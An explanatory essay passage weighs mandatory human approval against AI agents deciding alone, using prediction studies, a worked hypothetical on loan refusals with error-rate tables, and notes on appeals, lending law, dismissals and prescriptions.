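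Simple formulas have often done at least as well as experts. "Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction" (Grove and colleagues, 2000) compared the two across 136 studies, mostly on medical and psychological judgements. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Letting people overrule a good system can also reduce its benefit. "Discretion in Hiring" (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

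These results show that human judgement isn't automatically the safe choice, although they concern formulas and tests, which are easier to check than an agent that reads documents and plans its own steps. Waiting for a near-perfect machine can also cause harm. In "The Enemy of Good" (2017), Kalra and Groves simulated the introduction of self-driving cars and found that, under most of their assumptions, allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

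Approval also takes time and money that could help people in other ways. A doctor who signs 200 routine renewals a day has less time to see patients. A bank that needs an officer to approve every small loan may stop offering them because the interest doesn't cover the officer's time, and the customers who then go without are likely to be the poorest.

Opponents of mandatory approval also argue that it makes more sense to hold the manager who chose the agent and set its limits responsible for its record than the approver, because that manager can improve it. An approver who signs without looking adds no accountability. The firm is liable either way, as Air Canada found, and the signature mainly provides an employee to blame. Even approvers who do look miss many errors.

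The right to contest a decision requires a person to be available afterwards, which takes much less staff time than having someone approve every decision beforehand. But few people use such rights. KFF, a health research organisation, found that Americans with insurance from the public marketplaces appealed fewer than 1 percent of their denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44 percent of those appeals, which suggests that many people who never appealed would have won.

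### A refused loan

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a month for a $10,000 loan, and 800 of the applicants would repay it. One of the 800 is a translator who has just come back from parental leave. Her bank statements show four months without income, and the agent refuses her.

In this hypothetical case, the agent wrongly refuses 5 percent of good applicants, and loan officers wrongly refuse 8 percent. An officer who reviews refusals carefully catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, while an officer who just signs off on them catches 10 percent. Officers review appeals carefully.

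| Who decides | Good applicants still refused, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| Loan officers decide every application | 64 |
| The agent decides alone | 40 |
| The agent decides, and a tenth of those wrongly refused appeal | About 38 |
| The agent decides, and an officer signs each refusal | 36 |
| The agent decides, and half of those wrongly refused appeal | 28 |
| The agent decides, and an officer properly reviews each refusal | 16 |

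Applicants as a group do worst when every decision goes back to the officers, and requiring a signature helps only four of them. Both results support the opponents of mandatory approval. But the best result by far comes when a person really examines the decision, and a right to appeal does little if hardly anyone uses it.

Proper review takes time and can lose the bank money. If the agent also refuses 180 of the 200 people who would not repay, an officer has 220 refusals to read, which takes 110 hours a month at half an hour each. The officer will also approve some bad loans, and two or three could cost the bank much of what it earns on the 24 good ones. The bank might therefore have officers read only the agent's least certain refusals, and make appeals as easy as possible for the other refused applicants.

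The numbers also depend on the 5 and 8 percent error rates. If the rates were swapped, so that officers wrongly refused 5 percent of good applicants and the agent 8 percent, the officers alone would turn away 40 good applicants and the agent alone 64. With proper review of the agent's refusals, about 26 would be turned away, still fewer than with either alone. A bank that knows neither error rate can't tell whether its officers or its agent would wrongly refuse more applicants.

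For the translator, the averages matter less than what she can do next. If the refusal letter mentions only a low score, she has nothing specific to answer. If it says that the agent found no income from March to June, she can send proof of her leave, and a person can change the decision in minutes. In Europe, a bank that relies on the contract exception must already give her that chance. American law requires lenders to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. California's new rules would often not help her, because the state's privacy act excludes much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

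The translator might also prefer a loan officer from the start, since she knows her case is unusual. An opt-out like California's would let her choose one, which most directly answers the complaint that applicants never agreed to the risk. It would cost the bank little if few people used it. But California also lets a firm offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out, and then she would get a person only after the machine had turned her down.

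A person should decide whether to dismiss an employee, though an agent can gather the records. Dismissals are rare enough for a manager to examine each one closely. If a firm dismisses 20 people a year, spending ten hours on each case takes 200 hours in total, which is little compared with 20 people's livelihoods. Much of the evidence, such as a promise from a former boss or a conflict within the team, is also not in anyone's files.

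In hiring, nobody will read 300 applications properly for every vacancy, but a recruiter can still read a random sample of the rejected ones and check the totals across many vacancies for bias. In health care, an agent might renew routine prescriptions without approval once its record justifies it, while a doctor still decides whether to stop a treatment, because a patient who loses a medicine they need may be harmed before an appeal is decided.
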